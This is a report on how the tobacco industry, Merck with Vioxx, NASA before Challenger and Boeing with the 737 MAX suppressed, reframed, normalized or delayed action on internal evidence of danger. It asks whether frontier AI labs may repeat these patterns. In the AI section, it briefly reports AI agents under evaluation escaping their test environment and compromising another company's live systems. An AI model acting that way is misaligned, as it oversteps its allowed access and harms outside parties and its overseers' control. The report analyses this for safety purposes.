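# How tobacco companies, Merck, NASA and Boeing handled internal evidence of danger, and which patterns AI labs may repeat

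## The four cases and the ways an organisation can treat evidence of danger

Companies and agencies that build dangerous things usually hold the best evidence about the danger, because they run the tests and collect the accident reports, and their own engineers and doctors are often the first to worry. In this report, internal danger evidence means the test results, data, incident reports and staff warnings inside an organisation which indicate that its product or operation may cause serious harm. An organisation with such evidence can stop, but the American tobacco companies, the drug maker Merck, the space agency NASA and the aircraft maker Boeing each had it and carried on. Investigators later obtained enough of their internal papers to show how. Companies that build advanced AI now test their own products for danger while racing against rivals, so they have good reason to study these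 four cases.

Cigarettes cause lung cancer and heart disease, and they have killed far more people than the other three hazards combined. Outside researchers published strong evidence of the link with lung cancer in 1950. In 1953, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds reviewed the research for the company and reported that clinical data tended to confirm the link. The companies disputed it in public for decades and never withdrew cigarettes from sale. The terms of sale changed most in 1998, when the largest companies settled lawsuits by 46 states and agreed to restrict their advertising.

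Vioxx (generic name rofecoxib) was a Merck arthritis painkiller that raised the risk of heart attack and stroke. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in May 1999. According to *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*, Merck's VIGOR trial compared Vioxx with an older painkiller, naproxen, in 8,076 patients. Heart attacks occurred in 0.5 per cent of the Vioxx group and 0.1 per cent of the naproxen group. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* reports that the FDA had the trial results in June 2000, that the label carried a warning from April 2002, and that Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after a trial against placebo had shown the same danger. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* repeats an estimate from Graham and colleagues (2005) that Vioxx caused up to 120,000 cardiovascular events in the United States, 40,000 to 60,000 of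 them fatal.

Two solid-fuel boosters, which the contractor Morton Thiokol built in segments for NASA, helped lift the space shuttle to orbit. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments. In a 1977 pressure test, the joint opened when its designers had expected it to close, and engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center began to object in writing that year, as the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident later established. NASA began flying shuttles with this joint in 1981. On 28 January 1986, after a freezing night, a joint in *Challenger*'s right booster failed and seven astronauts died. NASA grounded the fleet, redesigned the joint and resumed flights in September 1988.

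Boeing's 737 MAX had flight software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) that could repeatedly push the nose down because of one faulty sensor. Boeing assumed that a pilot could respond in about four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds and found the condition "catastrophic". Six internal reports recorded the result, according to CBS News, but Boeing did not tell its customers or the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator. Crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 killed 346 people, and regulators grounded the aircraft within days of the second. *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says* (Levin, 2020) put the company's losses in the billions of dollars.

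### How long they carried on

In the table below, "public warning" means the first official one. Outside critics were sometimes earlier, as they were with smoking.

| Case | First strong internal evidence | First public warning | Decisive action | Years from evidence to action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | 1953: research review at R.J. Reynolds | 1957: statement by the US Surgeon General | 1998: settlement with 46 states | about 45 |
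| Vioxx | By June 2000: VIGOR trial | April 2002: warning on the label | September 2004: withdrawal | about 4 |
| *Challenger* | October 1977: Marshall engineer's report on the joint | None before the accident | January 1986: grounding of the fleet | about 8 |
| 737 MAX | November 2012: simulator result | November 2018: FAA directive after the first crash | March 2019: grounding | about 6 |

The dates of first evidence should be treated with caution, because whoever picks them already knows how the story ended. The eight years for *Challenger* become four if the count starts in November 1981, when hot gas first damaged an O-ring in flight, and three if it starts in December 1982, when Marshall's managers formally accepted that the second O-ring might not work as a backup. Even the 1977 date is open to dispute, because Thiokol's engineers knew the same test result and did not think it proved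 a significant problem. Leon Ray, the Marshall engineer who wrote the 1977 report, later came to see the boosters as an acceptable risk himself, according to the sociologist Diane Vaughan's *Theorizing disaster* (2004). The Boeing date depends on an email between two unidentified employees about what may have been a single simulator session, and the email became public only in September 2020, as Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* explains.

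Vioxx shows how a real signal can look weak. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib* used British patient records to examine when the danger would have become detectable in them. The association became statistically significant only in the drug's third year on the market, when current users had a 46 per cent higher rate of major cardiovascular events than past users. The second-year estimate was almost the same, at 48 per cent, but there were too few cases for an analyst at that point to rule out chance.

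### Four responses

*Suppression* means keeping evidence of danger from regulators, users or the public, or stopping the research that would produce it. The tobacco companies did this when they kept their own scientists' work on smoking and disease from being published.

*Reframing* means disclosing or discussing a finding with an interpretation that makes it look harmless. The VIGOR paper reported the difference in heart attacks between Vioxx and naproxen users, but suggested that naproxen had protected its users, much as aspirin does. That could explain the difference even if Vioxx had harmed no one.

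Vaughan uses the term *normalization of deviance* for what happens when people come to treat a departure from the expected standard as normal because no disaster has followed. The designers of the shuttle's boosters expected no hot gas to reach the O-rings. When some O-rings came back burnt, NASA and Thiokol worked out how much burning the joint could tolerate and kept flying the shuttle.

*Delay* means accepting that a hazard needs action but continuing to operate or sell until a later fix. After the first MAX crash, while Boeing worked on a change to MCAS, airlines carried passengers on planes with the old version for more than four months.

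These labels describe decisions, so more than one can apply to the same organisation. In April 2001, Merck's own pooled analysis of two trials in Alzheimer's patients showed a significant increase in deaths among those taking Vioxx. According to *Reporting bias in medical research*, the company neither disclosed this to the FDA nor published it in a timely way. That looks like suppression, or at least a long disclosure lag (the time between learning of a hazard and telling those affected, the regulator or the public). NASA normalized the O-ring damage and also kept postponing a permanent repair, because money went first to problems that seemed more serious.

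Reframing is the hardest of the four to judge, because the harmless interpretation is sometimes true. VIGOR had no placebo group, so the trial alone could not show whether Vioxx had caused heart attacks or naproxen had prevented them. An honest scientist could have favoured the naproxen explanation in 2000. Reframing becomes a problem when a company relies on the harmless interpretation to keep selling its product before anyone has tested that interpretation.

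### Calculation or sincere mistake

Why would people with such evidence carry on? One answer is that they did a sum. Vaughan (1998), in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, describes this "amoral calculator" model, which she takes from Kagan and Scholz (1984), as the most widely accepted picture of corporate crime at the time. The managers in it know the risk. They go ahead when

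G > p × L

where G is the gain from going ahead, L is the penalty if they have to answer for it, and p is the chance that they will. Vaughan gives two cases that seem to fit. Executives who fixed prices for heavy electrical equipment admitted that they had known it was illegal. At Ford, documents about the Pinto car set the cost of a redesign against a money value for the lives that would be lost without one. If the model is right, the cure is to raise the penalty or the odds of paying it.

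Direct evidence of such sums is thinner than the model's popularity would lead one to expect. Grabosky (1989), whose work Vaughan cites, went through 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies and found careful weighing of costs and benefits in only two. (Public bodies have no shareholders, so the count bears more on NASA than on Merck or Boeing.)

Vaughan reached her own explanation after looking for an amoral calculator and not finding one. She chose *Challenger* as a likely example of misconduct and examined in depth three of the rule violations that the Presidential Commission had identified. She found that NASA's managers had followed NASA's rules in all three. She concluded that the accident was a case of "mistake, not misconduct", in which competent people had followed procedure, analysed each piece of damage and sincerely believed that the shuttle was safe to fly. The engineers who opposed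 the final launch had produced the analyses that justified earlier launches.

Not everyone accepts this. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the Commission's view was that managers had known or should have known that the joints were hazardous. Allinson's *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto* mocks Vaughan's book as a theory in which the launch decision was a mere blip in business as usual. Part of this dispute is about blame, which sincerity does little to settle, because a person can believe that something is safe and still have had every reason to find out that it wasn't. On what people believed, Vaughan seems to have the stronger case, because so much of her material dates from before the accident, when nobody had a disaster to explain away.

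A bigger fine may deter people who weigh the expected penalty against the gain, but it won't influence those who see no danger and therefore expect no fine.

Calculating organisations should also leave different documents from sincere believers. A calculator's files should describe the danger plainly and record some decision about who must not see that description. A sincere believer's files should contain analyses that find the risk tolerable, addressed to reviewers who could have objected. On that test the tobacco companies look like calculators and NASA mostly does not. Merck and Boeing are harder to place, and the replies of the accused should be considered too. *Merck's Actions Surrounding Vioxx* (Heinley, 2006), written for Merck, calls any suggestion of improper conduct "simply false". A company may also be mixed, with some people calculating and others believing what the calculators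 tell them.

### Pressure, secrecy and the burden of proof

*Production pressure* is pressure from schedules, costs or rivals that makes stopping expensive. Both explanations include it. A calculator counts it as part of G, while in Vaughan's account it acts earlier, by shaping what people notice and consider reasonable. A manager on the booster project told Vaughan that he had spent far more time on the parachutes than on the joints. If a parachute failed, the booster sank and NASA had to pay for another, whereas the eroding O-rings "didn't have serious economic consequences".

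*Structural secrecy* is the loss of safety information through division of labour and reporting lines, without anyone intending to hide it. Before a shuttle launch, engineers at the lowest level of review could argue for a whole day over thick packages of charts. Vaughan found that by the top level, the package had shrunk to two pages and the discussion to ten minutes, and the contradictory data had dropped out. For the person at the top, the result is much the same as suppression. This is one reason why outsiders often suspect a cover-up, and why internal documents are needed to tell whether there was one.

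The *burden of proof* is the duty to prove one's case before a decision, and it can fall on those who say a system is safe or on those who say it is not. If the data are compatible with both views, neither side can prove its case, so the side with the burden loses, even if everyone reads the data correctly and nobody lies. NASA's reviews normally required engineers to show that a launch was safe. On the night before *Challenger* flew, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, Robert Lund, first recommended against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit and then gave way. He told the Presidential Commission, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," which his engineers could not do.

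### The question for AI developers

A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. Misalignment means that a model pursues goals, or uses methods, that its developers did not intend and would not approve of. In July 2026, for example, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped from their test environment and compromised another company's live systems.

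Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, cite that incident and argue that the labs already work under the conditions that preceded *Challenger* and the MAX crashes: production pressure, structural secrecy and a burden of proof that has shifted onto those who urge caution. They admit that they have no conclusive evidence. The departures of safety researchers and the revisions of safety policies they cite would look much the same if the labs were simply learning under difficult conditions.

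If a frontier lab found evidence of misalignment in a model it wanted to release, with a rival close behind, its staff might suppress the evidence, reframe it, get used to it, or promise a fix and carry on in the meantime. The four cases can suggest which response is most likely and what has interrupted it before. The labs' conduct in 2025 and 2026 offers a first, partial check on the answer.

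## Suppression and manufactured doubt: the tobacco companies

Outside scientists published the first evidence against cigarettes, so the tobacco companies could not hide it. They did hide what their own staff thought of that evidence and, later, the results from their own laboratories. For more than forty years they maintained in public that whether smoking caused disease was still an open question. That position required secrecy, because their own scientists' findings would have contradicted it.

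### The evidence, 1950 to 1953

The first solid evidence linking smoking to lung cancer came out in 1950, as de Camargo (2026) notes in *Social Studies of Science and denialism*. In one study that year, the British researchers Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill interviewed 709 hospital patients with lung cancer and 709 patients of similar age with other illnesses. Only 2 of the 649 men with lung cancer had never smoked, compared with 27 of the 649 other men. The cancer patients had also smoked more heavily. A study like this cannot rule out a third factor, such as heredity, that makes some people more likely both to smoke and to develop cancer.

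Ernst Wynder, Evarts Graham and their colleagues closed part of that gap in 1953 by painting cigarette tar on the backs of mice. According to the Cancer Research Institute, an American charity, 44 per cent of the animals eventually developed skin cancer. The companies often pointed out that mouse skin differs from human lungs. But the researchers had chosen which mice to paint, so an inherited taste for tobacco could not explain the tumours.

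Claude Teague, the Reynolds chemist whose review supported the link, had finished it in February 1953, about ten months before the mouse results appeared. He worked from published papers that outsiders could also read, but the review was sensitive because a Reynolds chemist had written it. From then on, Reynolds could not truthfully claim that its own experts had examined the research and found no support for the link.

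### A joint reply

In December 1953 the presidents of Philip Morris, Reynolds, Brown & Williamson, Lorillard and American Tobacco met to plan a response, and they hired the public relations firm Hill and Knowlton. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit in *USA v. Council for Tobacco Research, et al* (2009), they agreed that no company would suggest to the public that its cigarettes were less risky than anyone else's. Hill and Knowlton recorded the agreement in a planning memo, which said that nobody would claim that filters, toasting or a longer butt made a brand "less likely to cause you-know-what".

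The firm's head, John W. Hill, convinced the presidents that they would do better to fund research and use it to amplify the sceptics than to shun science, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* (Braun, Klingelhöfer and colleagues, 2024).

On 4 January 1954 the companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as a full-page advertisement in newspapers across the country. They told readers that nobody had proved that cigarettes cause lung cancer, that they believed their products were not harmful to health, and that scientists needed to do more research. They called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business". They also promised to pay for research through a new body, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research.

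Hill and Knowlton judged the committee by its publicity. In June 1954 the committee introduced its scientific director, the cancer researcher Clarence Cook Little, at a press conference, and the firm tallied the coverage, which included NBC's *Today* programme, a 600-word wire story and a radio item sent to 1,400 stations. The committee now had the basis for "a long-range plan of public relations", according to one of the memos that the Los Angeles Times (1994) printed.

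The Frank Statement was easier to defend when it appeared than it was later. In Philip Morris USA's *Corrected Post-Trial Brief of Joint Defendants* (2005), the companies argued that the statement's pledges were not false when made and that they had later kept them. They also had some scientific support. Ronald Fisher, a founder of modern statistics, was still arguing in the late 1950s for a hereditary explanation of the link between smoking and lung cancer. Teague's survey is evidence against Reynolds, but one chemist's reading of the literature doesn't establish what the company believed.

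That excuse did not hold for long. In 1958 three scientists connected with British American Tobacco, the parent company of Brown & Williamson, toured laboratories in the United States and Canada. They reported that all but one of the people they met believed smoking caused lung cancer. Yet Braun and colleagues note that in 1999 the companies still held that the health hazards were unproven, although some company scientists privately disagreed.

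### How the companies produced doubt

*The science of spin* (Goldberg and Vandenberg, 2021) defines manufactured doubt, roughly, as the deliberate misrepresentation of knowable facts to promote an agenda, often to make money. The paper compares the tobacco campaign with four others, including those of the coal and sugar industries. Manufactured doubt works alongside suppression by adding material that makes the evidence still public look weaker.

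In 1969, an unnamed writer at Brown & Williamson wrote, "Doubt is our product," and called doubt the best way to compete with the "body of fact" already in the public's mind. On this view, the companies only needed to give people who wanted to keep smoking a reason to put off quitting, which they could do without winning the scientific argument.

Fred Panzer, a public relations specialist at the Tobacco Institute (the industry's lobbying body), wrote in a 1972 memo to its president that the industry had relied for nearly twenty years on a single strategy of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". He was complaining, because he thought the strategy had worked well as a defense but could never win. SourceWatch, a wiki about corporate influence, reproduces the passage from the later court judgment.

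Much of the doubt came from real research. The committee funded university scientists, many of whom did good work, but little of it tested whether cigarettes caused disease in smokers. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* (Gilmore, Barry and Fabbri, 2025) calls this "distracting" science, such as studies of other causes of cancer and heart disease. Peer review cannot stop it, because each study may be technically sound. The public is misled only when a company presents the whole programme as a sign that experts are still undecided. The industry's joint bodies also paid for "special projects", which were meant to produce favourable results and expert witnesses for lawsuits.

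The companies also promoted scientists who doubted the link. Little had run the organisation that became the American Cancer Society, and he believed that heredity largely decided who got cancer. He seems to have held that view sincerely, which made him more useful to the companies because they didn't have to tell him what to say. Reporters who wanted balance could quote a distinguished scientist on each side.

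The companies also demanded stronger proof from those who said cigarettes were dangerous, and made themselves the judges of whether anyone had provided it. When critics cited studies of patients, industry spokesmen replied that statistics could not prove cause. When critics cited the mouse experiments, the spokesmen replied that nobody smokes through the skin. De Camargo lists such "impossible expectations" among the standard techniques of science denial. The objection about statistics is sometimes right, and it was reasonable against the hospital studies of 1950 alone. But in the five campaigns Goldberg and Vandenberg compared, only the tobacco industry kept questioning causation this way after strong evidence had come in.

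### Containing what the companies knew

The companies' knowledge of nicotine was harder for outsiders to duplicate than their knowledge of cancer, because much of it came from research they had paid for. In July 1963 Addison Yeaman, general counsel of Brown & Williamson, considered studies that British American Tobacco had commissioned and wrote, "We are, then, in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug."

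Brown & Williamson did not send the nicotine studies to the committee that was then reviewing the evidence on smoking for the US Surgeon General. In January 1964 the committee concluded that cigarettes caused lung cancer in men, but it classed smoking as a habit rather than an addiction. It might have done so even if it had seen the studies. A Surgeon General's report did not call nicotine addictive until 1988.

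Some companies also seem to have agreed not to look for certain kinds of evidence. SourceWatch's *Gentleman's Agreement* quotes William Farone, a former Philip Morris scientist, who testified in 2002 that colleagues and superiors had told him manufacturers had agreed not to conduct in-house biological research on the cigarettes they sold. It also quotes Frank Colby of Reynolds, who reported in 1981 that Philip Morris was not living up to the "alleged 'gentlemen's agreement'" because it had kept animal laboratories in the United States for at least three or four years.

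Neither man claimed to have made the agreement, and Colby wrote "alleged", so its terms remain uncertain. But a complaint about a breach makes little sense unless somebody at Reynolds thought there was an agreement. The companies' actions also suggest there was one. Reynolds shut its animal laboratory in 1970. A year later Philip Morris bought one in Cologne, which its head of research had recommended for "things which we are reluctant to do in this country".

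The companies also tried to use legal privilege to keep research out of court. Under American law, this privilege usually lets clients withhold what they tell their lawyers to get advice and what their lawyers write in preparing a case. It does not protect facts, so a laboratory result does not become secret because a lawyer has received a copy. The companies had lawyers select projects and receive scientific reports, so that when a plaintiff asked for the papers, the company could call them legal work. Gilmore and colleagues describe this as covert science, which lawyers controlled so that the companies could hide the findings.

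In a 1985 note, a Brown & Williamson lawyer recommended that staff pull certain research files as "deadwood", with a view to shipping them to the parent company in Britain. He also recommended that nobody make notes or lists about the removal.

Legal caution affected products as well as papers. The companies had been trying to develop a "safe" cigarette since at least the 1950s. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report* (Tan, Kyriss and Glantz, 2013) says these efforts waned in the 1980s, partly because of technical failures and partly because lawyers worried that selling a safer cigarette would raise questions about all of a company's others.

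### The rats that worked for nicotine

Philip Morris hired the psychologist Victor DeNoble in 1980 to help find a substitute for nicotine that would act on the brain in the same way without straining the heart. He and his colleague Paul Mele, at the company's laboratories in Richmond, Virginia, first had to establish how nicotine itself affected behaviour.

DeNoble and Mele fitted rats with a fine tube leading into a vein and gave them a lever to press for small doses of nicotine. The rats pressed much more for nicotine than for salt water. When the researchers replaced the nicotine with salt water, the rats gradually stopped pressing. They then gave the rats a drug that blocks nicotine's action in the brain, and the rats pressed less. A similar drug that hardly enters the brain did not have this effect. The rats were evidently pressing the lever for nicotine's effect on their brains.

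Researchers call this behaviour self-administration and use it to screen drugs for abuse potential. Rats also press levers for cocaine and heroin. Philip Morris publicly denied that nicotine was addictive, but its own staff now had results that any specialist would have counted as evidence that it was. The experiments did not prove that people become addicted to cigarettes, and DeNoble and Mele saw no physical withdrawal in the rats when the nicotine stopped, as the company later emphasised.

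The journal *Psychopharmacology* accepted a paper on the work in 1983, but Philip Morris made DeNoble and Mele withdraw it. In April 1984 the company closed the laboratory, and the animals were killed. DeNoble later testified that the company had feared the results might hurt it in lawsuits. He had lost his laboratory and was recalling events from ten years earlier, so his testimony alone might not be conclusive, but the company's later behaviour supports it. One of its lawyers wrote to Mele that he had broken his confidentiality agreement. *Psychopharmacology* published one of the blocked studies in 2006.

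The closure hid a result and ended research that could have produced others. That research included the search for a nicotine substitute that would be less harmful to the heart.

### How the files came out

In April 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told a committee of Congress, under oath, that they believed nicotine was not addictive. Two weeks later DeNoble and Mele described their rat experiments to the same committee. That spring someone sent several thousand pages of Brown & Williamson papers, including Yeaman's memo, to Stanton Glantz, a tobacco researcher at the University of California. The company had hired a law firm to sort its papers for its legal defence, which brought the most damaging ones together. Merrell Williams, a paralegal at the firm, had secretly copied the pages that Glantz received.

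The far larger release came through the courts. Minnesota had sued the companies, and early in 1998 a judge there ordered them to hand over about 39,000 documents that they had called privileged. He relied on a rule that removes that privilege when a client has used a lawyer to further a crime or fraud. Minnesota settled that May, and the settlement with 46 other states followed in November. *The Policy Dystopia Model* (Smith and McDaniel, 2016) puts the 1994 leak at a few thousand documents and the 1998 release at millions. Anyone can now search the documents online.

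Critics could already show that the companies were wrong about smoking, but from 1994 they could also use the archive to show that people inside the companies had believed something different from what the companies were saying.

### The racketeering judgment

In September 1999 the US government sued nine cigarette manufacturers and two of their joint organisations under RICO, a racketeering law that Congress had aimed mainly at organised crime. The government had to show that the companies had conducted a joint enterprise through a pattern of fraud. Judge Gladys Kessler heard the case without a jury. The trial began in September 2004 and lasted nine months. In all, 84 witnesses testified in person, and the exhibits numbered almost 14,000.

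Before the trial, Philip Morris kept deleting emails for at least two years after the court ordered it to preserve them. It had to pay $2.75 million for failing to keep evidence, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's history of the case.

Kessler ruled against the companies on 17 August 2006. In a later *Memorandum Opinion* (2016), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia looked back on a judgment with more than 4,000 findings of fact and "overwhelming evidence" of an illegal racketeering enterprise. Kessler found that the companies had falsely denied:

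- that smoking causes disease, and that second-hand smoke does too;
- that smoking and nicotine are addictive, and that they designed cigarettes to deliver enough nicotine to keep people addicted;
- that "light" and low-tar cigarettes were no real improvement;
- that they marketed to young people.

She also found that they had suppressed documents and research to stop the public from learning the truth and to limit their liability in court. In a finding reproduced in the Blackstone Today blog post *DOJ's RICO Win Against Tobacco* (2009), she named a third motive, avoiding regulation.

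The government also argued that the companies deliberately held back feasible designs for less hazardous cigarettes, but Kessler found that it had not proved this. The lawyers' worries that Tan and colleagues describe may well have been real, but they don't show that the companies had a safer cigarette ready and chose not to sell it.

The government was also largely unable to obtain money from the companies. An appeal court had ruled in 2005 that it could not use this part of RICO to take away past profits. At the close of the trial, government lawyers asked for $14.5 billion, including $10 billion for a programme to help people stop smoking. Kessler concluded that she could order only measures to prevent future fraud, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*. She ordered the companies to stop making false claims, publish corrective statements and keep their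 internal documents open to the public.

In May 2009 the appeal court upheld most of the judgment, but it dismissed the case against the two joint organisations and sent four points in the order back to Kessler. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2010. After another appeal ruling in 2015, the companies no longer had to announce that they had deliberately deceived the public, according to Justia's summary of *United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2015). The corrective statements ran in 2017 and 2018, according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*.

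### The companies' defence

The companies said they had expressed an honest opinion on an unsettled question. If so, they had not committed fraud, which requires an intent to deceive. The argument failed because evidence from the archive indicated at trial that the companies had acknowledged internally, as fact, that smoking caused disease, while their advertisements and press releases denied it.

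On appeal, the companies argued more subtly that if a scientist in one department knew the truth while an executive in another sincerely denied it, nobody had lied. Structural secrecy can produce this situation. The appeal judges did not rule that a court may combine what different employees knew to establish a corporate intent to deceive, and they did not need to, because they found enough evidence that the executives responsible for the statements knew the truth themselves.

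The companies also argued that everybody already knew smoking was dangerous. This defence has some force, since nine in ten Americans told the pollster Gallup in 1954 that they had heard smoking might cause lung cancer, and cigarette packs carried a warning from 1966. But many people who hear a claim don't believe it, and the companies had spent heavily to keep people from believing this one. Under American law, a false statement can also be fraud even if it deceives nobody, as long as a reasonable person would consider it important.

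Low-tar cigarettes are an even stronger example, because the public plainly did not know that smokers took in more tar than the label suggested. By the late 1960s and early 1970s, the companies knew that smokers of these brands made up for the missing nicotine by puffing more often, inhaling more deeply or covering the filter's ventilation holes with their fingers. According to evidence at trial, the companies understood this better than regulators and public health experts did for some time, while they advertised the brands to people who were worried about their health.

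The companies also claimed the protection of the First Amendment, which guarantees free speech and the right to petition the government. The appeal court replied that the amendment does not protect deliberately false or misleading statements, according to Tobacco Control Laws' summary of *United States v. Philip Morris USA*. Protection therefore depended on what the companies had believed. A company may publish a mistaken advertisement about science if it sincerely believes the claims, but these companies' own papers showed that they did not.

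### Why the companies needed one another

In 1953, the cigarette companies agreed not to compete on health. Without that agreement, competition would probably have made it hard to keep the dangers of smoking secret. A company with a slightly safer cigarette would have had a strong reason to advertise it, and a small company could have won customers by admitting what the large ones denied. The agreement removed much of that risk, which made it safer for each company to claim that the harm from smoking was still an open question.

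The companies did not keep the promise perfectly. They competed over filters in the 1950s and over low tar later, and their advertisements hinted strongly at health. But by hinting that one brand was milder, they could reassure smokers without conceding that any brand killed people. Saying that a rival's cigarettes caused cancer was dangerous for a company because the claim would have applied to its own cigarettes too.

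Biological research carried a similar risk. If one company had found tumours in animals that inhaled its smoke, plaintiffs could have used the result against every company that sold a similar product. The companies therefore had a clear reason for their reported understanding about in-house animal research, even if its exact terms are lost. The risk also explains why Colby would keep watch on a competitor's laboratory, since a company's own discretion gave it little protection if another's scientists could publish.

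Shared organisations made the arrangement last. The manufacturers put executives on the boards of the research council and the Tobacco Institute, and the Institute trained company representatives in a common message. When second-hand smoke became an issue, the companies founded another joint body, the Center for Indoor Air Research, to make research they coordinated appear independent. An executive who voiced doubts about the public position was therefore breaking with the whole industry as well as their employer.

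Liggett, one of the smallest manufacturers, broke with the other companies in 1997. It admitted that smoking causes cancer and is addictive, put disclosures on its packs and began to cooperate with the state attorneys general. Other companies went to court to stop it from handing over joint legal papers. Liggett's break was not the only cause of the 1998 settlements, because the leak and the Minnesota lawsuit were already damaging the industry. Kessler treated the break as a withdrawal from the conspiracy and imposed no injunction on Liggett.

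## Reframing an ambiguous result: Merck and Vioxx

The tobacco companies manufactured doubt about evidence that outsiders had published, but the main evidence against Vioxx came from Merck's own VIGOR trial. Merck announced the result within weeks of the trial's end, then sold Vioxx for another four and a half years on the assumption that naproxen, the older painkiller used for comparison, had protected its users' hearts.

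### The first worry

Older painkillers such as ibuprofen and naproxen block two enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. Blocking COX-2 relieves pain and swelling, but blocking COX-1 weakens the stomach's defences, so these drugs can cause ulcers and bleeding. Vioxx and its rival Celebrex were meant to block only COX-2.

Both enzymes also affect clotting. Platelets, the cell fragments that form clots, make thromboxane, which promotes clotting. Blood vessel walls make prostacyclin, which opposes clotting and widens the vessels. *Cardiovascular safety of rofecoxib (Vioxx)* explains that drugs of this type suppress prostacyclin but not thromboxane, so in principle they could make clots more likely.

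In 1996 and 1997 Merck sponsored a study of healthy volunteers in which Vioxx cut the traces of prostacyclin in their urine by about half. *What have we learnt from Vioxx?* (Krumholz, Ross and colleagues, 2007) reports that Merck officials asked the academic researchers to soften their interpretation. The researchers had written that the drug decreased prostacyclin production, and they changed this to say that COX-2 "may play a role" in that production.

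A marker in urine is only indirect evidence about heart attacks, and some scientists thought that blocking COX-2 might prevent them by reducing inflammation inside diseased arteries. Still, Merck had a reason to watch for heart attacks before it had seen any. Ted Mayer, a lawyer for Merck, wrote in the BMJ's online responses to *What have we learnt from Vioxx?* (2007) that the company had sent the volunteer study to the FDA, consulted outside experts and, on their advice, set up an independent panel to judge suspected heart and clotting events in its later trials.

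Some of its staff also saw that the question could hurt sales. California Healthline's *Internal E-mails Indicate Merck Was Aware of Vioxx Risks*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes emails from the planning of the trials. In 1997 one official wrote that a trial would show more clots on Vioxx unless the patients also took aspirin, and that such a result would "kill the drug". But aspirin harms the stomach, so allowing it would have hidden Vioxx's main advantage. A colleague, Alise Reicin, proposed excluding people at high risk of heart trouble so that a difference between the groups "would not be evident". There was also an innocent reason to exclude them, since many such people need daily aspirin, which the trial would forbid.

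### Twenty heart attacks against four

Merck began the VIGOR trial in January 1999 to show that Vioxx was easier on the stomach than naproxen. Merck randomly split 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis into two groups of almost equal size. One group took 50 mg of Vioxx a day, twice the highest approved daily dose for osteoarthritis, and the other took a standard dose of naproxen. Treatment lasted about nine months.

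Patients who took Vioxx in the trial had about half as many stomach ulcers, bleeds and similar events as those who took naproxen. FDA reviewers Villalba and Li recorded that Merck asked the agency in June 2000 to remove the stomach warning from the label. But 20 patients on Vioxx had heart attacks in the trial, compared with 4 on naproxen.

The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether Vioxx had caused heart attacks, naproxen had prevented them, or both. Merck's explanation, that naproxen was protective, had a basis in biology because naproxen, like aspirin, stops platelets from clumping.

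It is possible to work out how good naproxen would have to be. Suppose Vioxx had no effect on the heart. Then the 20 heart attacks in the Vioxx group are what such patients would have had anyway, and the naproxen group should have had about 20 as well. It had 4, so naproxen must have prevented 16 of the 20:

1 − 4/20 = 0.80, or 80 per cent

Even aspirin, which doctors prescribe to prevent heart attacks, prevents fewer than half of them in trials. *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (Jüni, Nartey and colleagues, 2004) combined 11 observational studies and estimated that naproxen prevented about 14 per cent, with a plausible range of 1 to 25 per cent. The paper concluded that this effect was too small to explain the VIGOR result.

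The same calculation works if both explanations are partly true. If naproxen prevents a fraction *s* of heart attacks, then Vioxx by itself multiplies the risk by 5 × (1 − *s*).

| Share of heart attacks that naproxen prevents | What Vioxx must then do to the risk |
|---|---|
| None | Multiply it by 5 |
| 14 per cent (Jüni and colleagues' estimate) | Multiply it by 4.3 |
| 50 per cent (better than aspirin) | Multiply it by 2.5 |
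| 80 per cent | Nothing |

Even on a very generous estimate of naproxen's protection against heart attacks, Vioxx more than doubled the risk. But there were only 24 heart attacks in all, so chance could have had a big effect on the result. By the usual approximation, the true ratio could have been anywhere from about 1.7 to 15. At the bottom of that range, naproxen would need to prevent only about 40 per cent of heart attacks, which is not far from aspirin's best results. So the naproxen explanation wasn't absurd in 2000, but it required both that naproxen work about as well as aspirin at its best and that the Vioxx group have some bad luck. The idea that Vioxx caused heart attacks required neither, and the volunteer study had already suggested how it might.

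### What Merck wrote in private and in public

Edward Scolnick, Merck's research chief, saw the results in March 2000 and wrote to colleagues that the heart problems "are clearly there". He called them "mechanism-based", meaning they came from the way Vioxx works in the body. He also wanted more data before Merck presented the results, so that the world would see the heart problems as an effect of all COX-2 drugs rather than only Merck's. In April he told a colleague he was in "minor agony" over his fears, according to Insurance Journal's *Merck Scientist Testifies on Concerns About Vioxx Safety, Pressure from FDA* (2005).

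Merck mentioned none of this in its public statements. On 27 March the company announced the trial's result and attributed the difference to naproxen. A month after Scolnick's email, it issued a release confirming the "favorable cardiovascular safety profile" of Vioxx and reporting "NO DIFFERENCE" in cardiovascular events between Vioxx and placebo or other older painkillers. VIGOR had no placebo group, so the placebo comparison must have come from other trials.

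Scolnick's email shows that Merck's most senior scientist immediately thought that Vioxx caused heart attacks. It doesn't prove that Merck knew this, because the email was his first reaction to a frightening result and he was free to change his mind.

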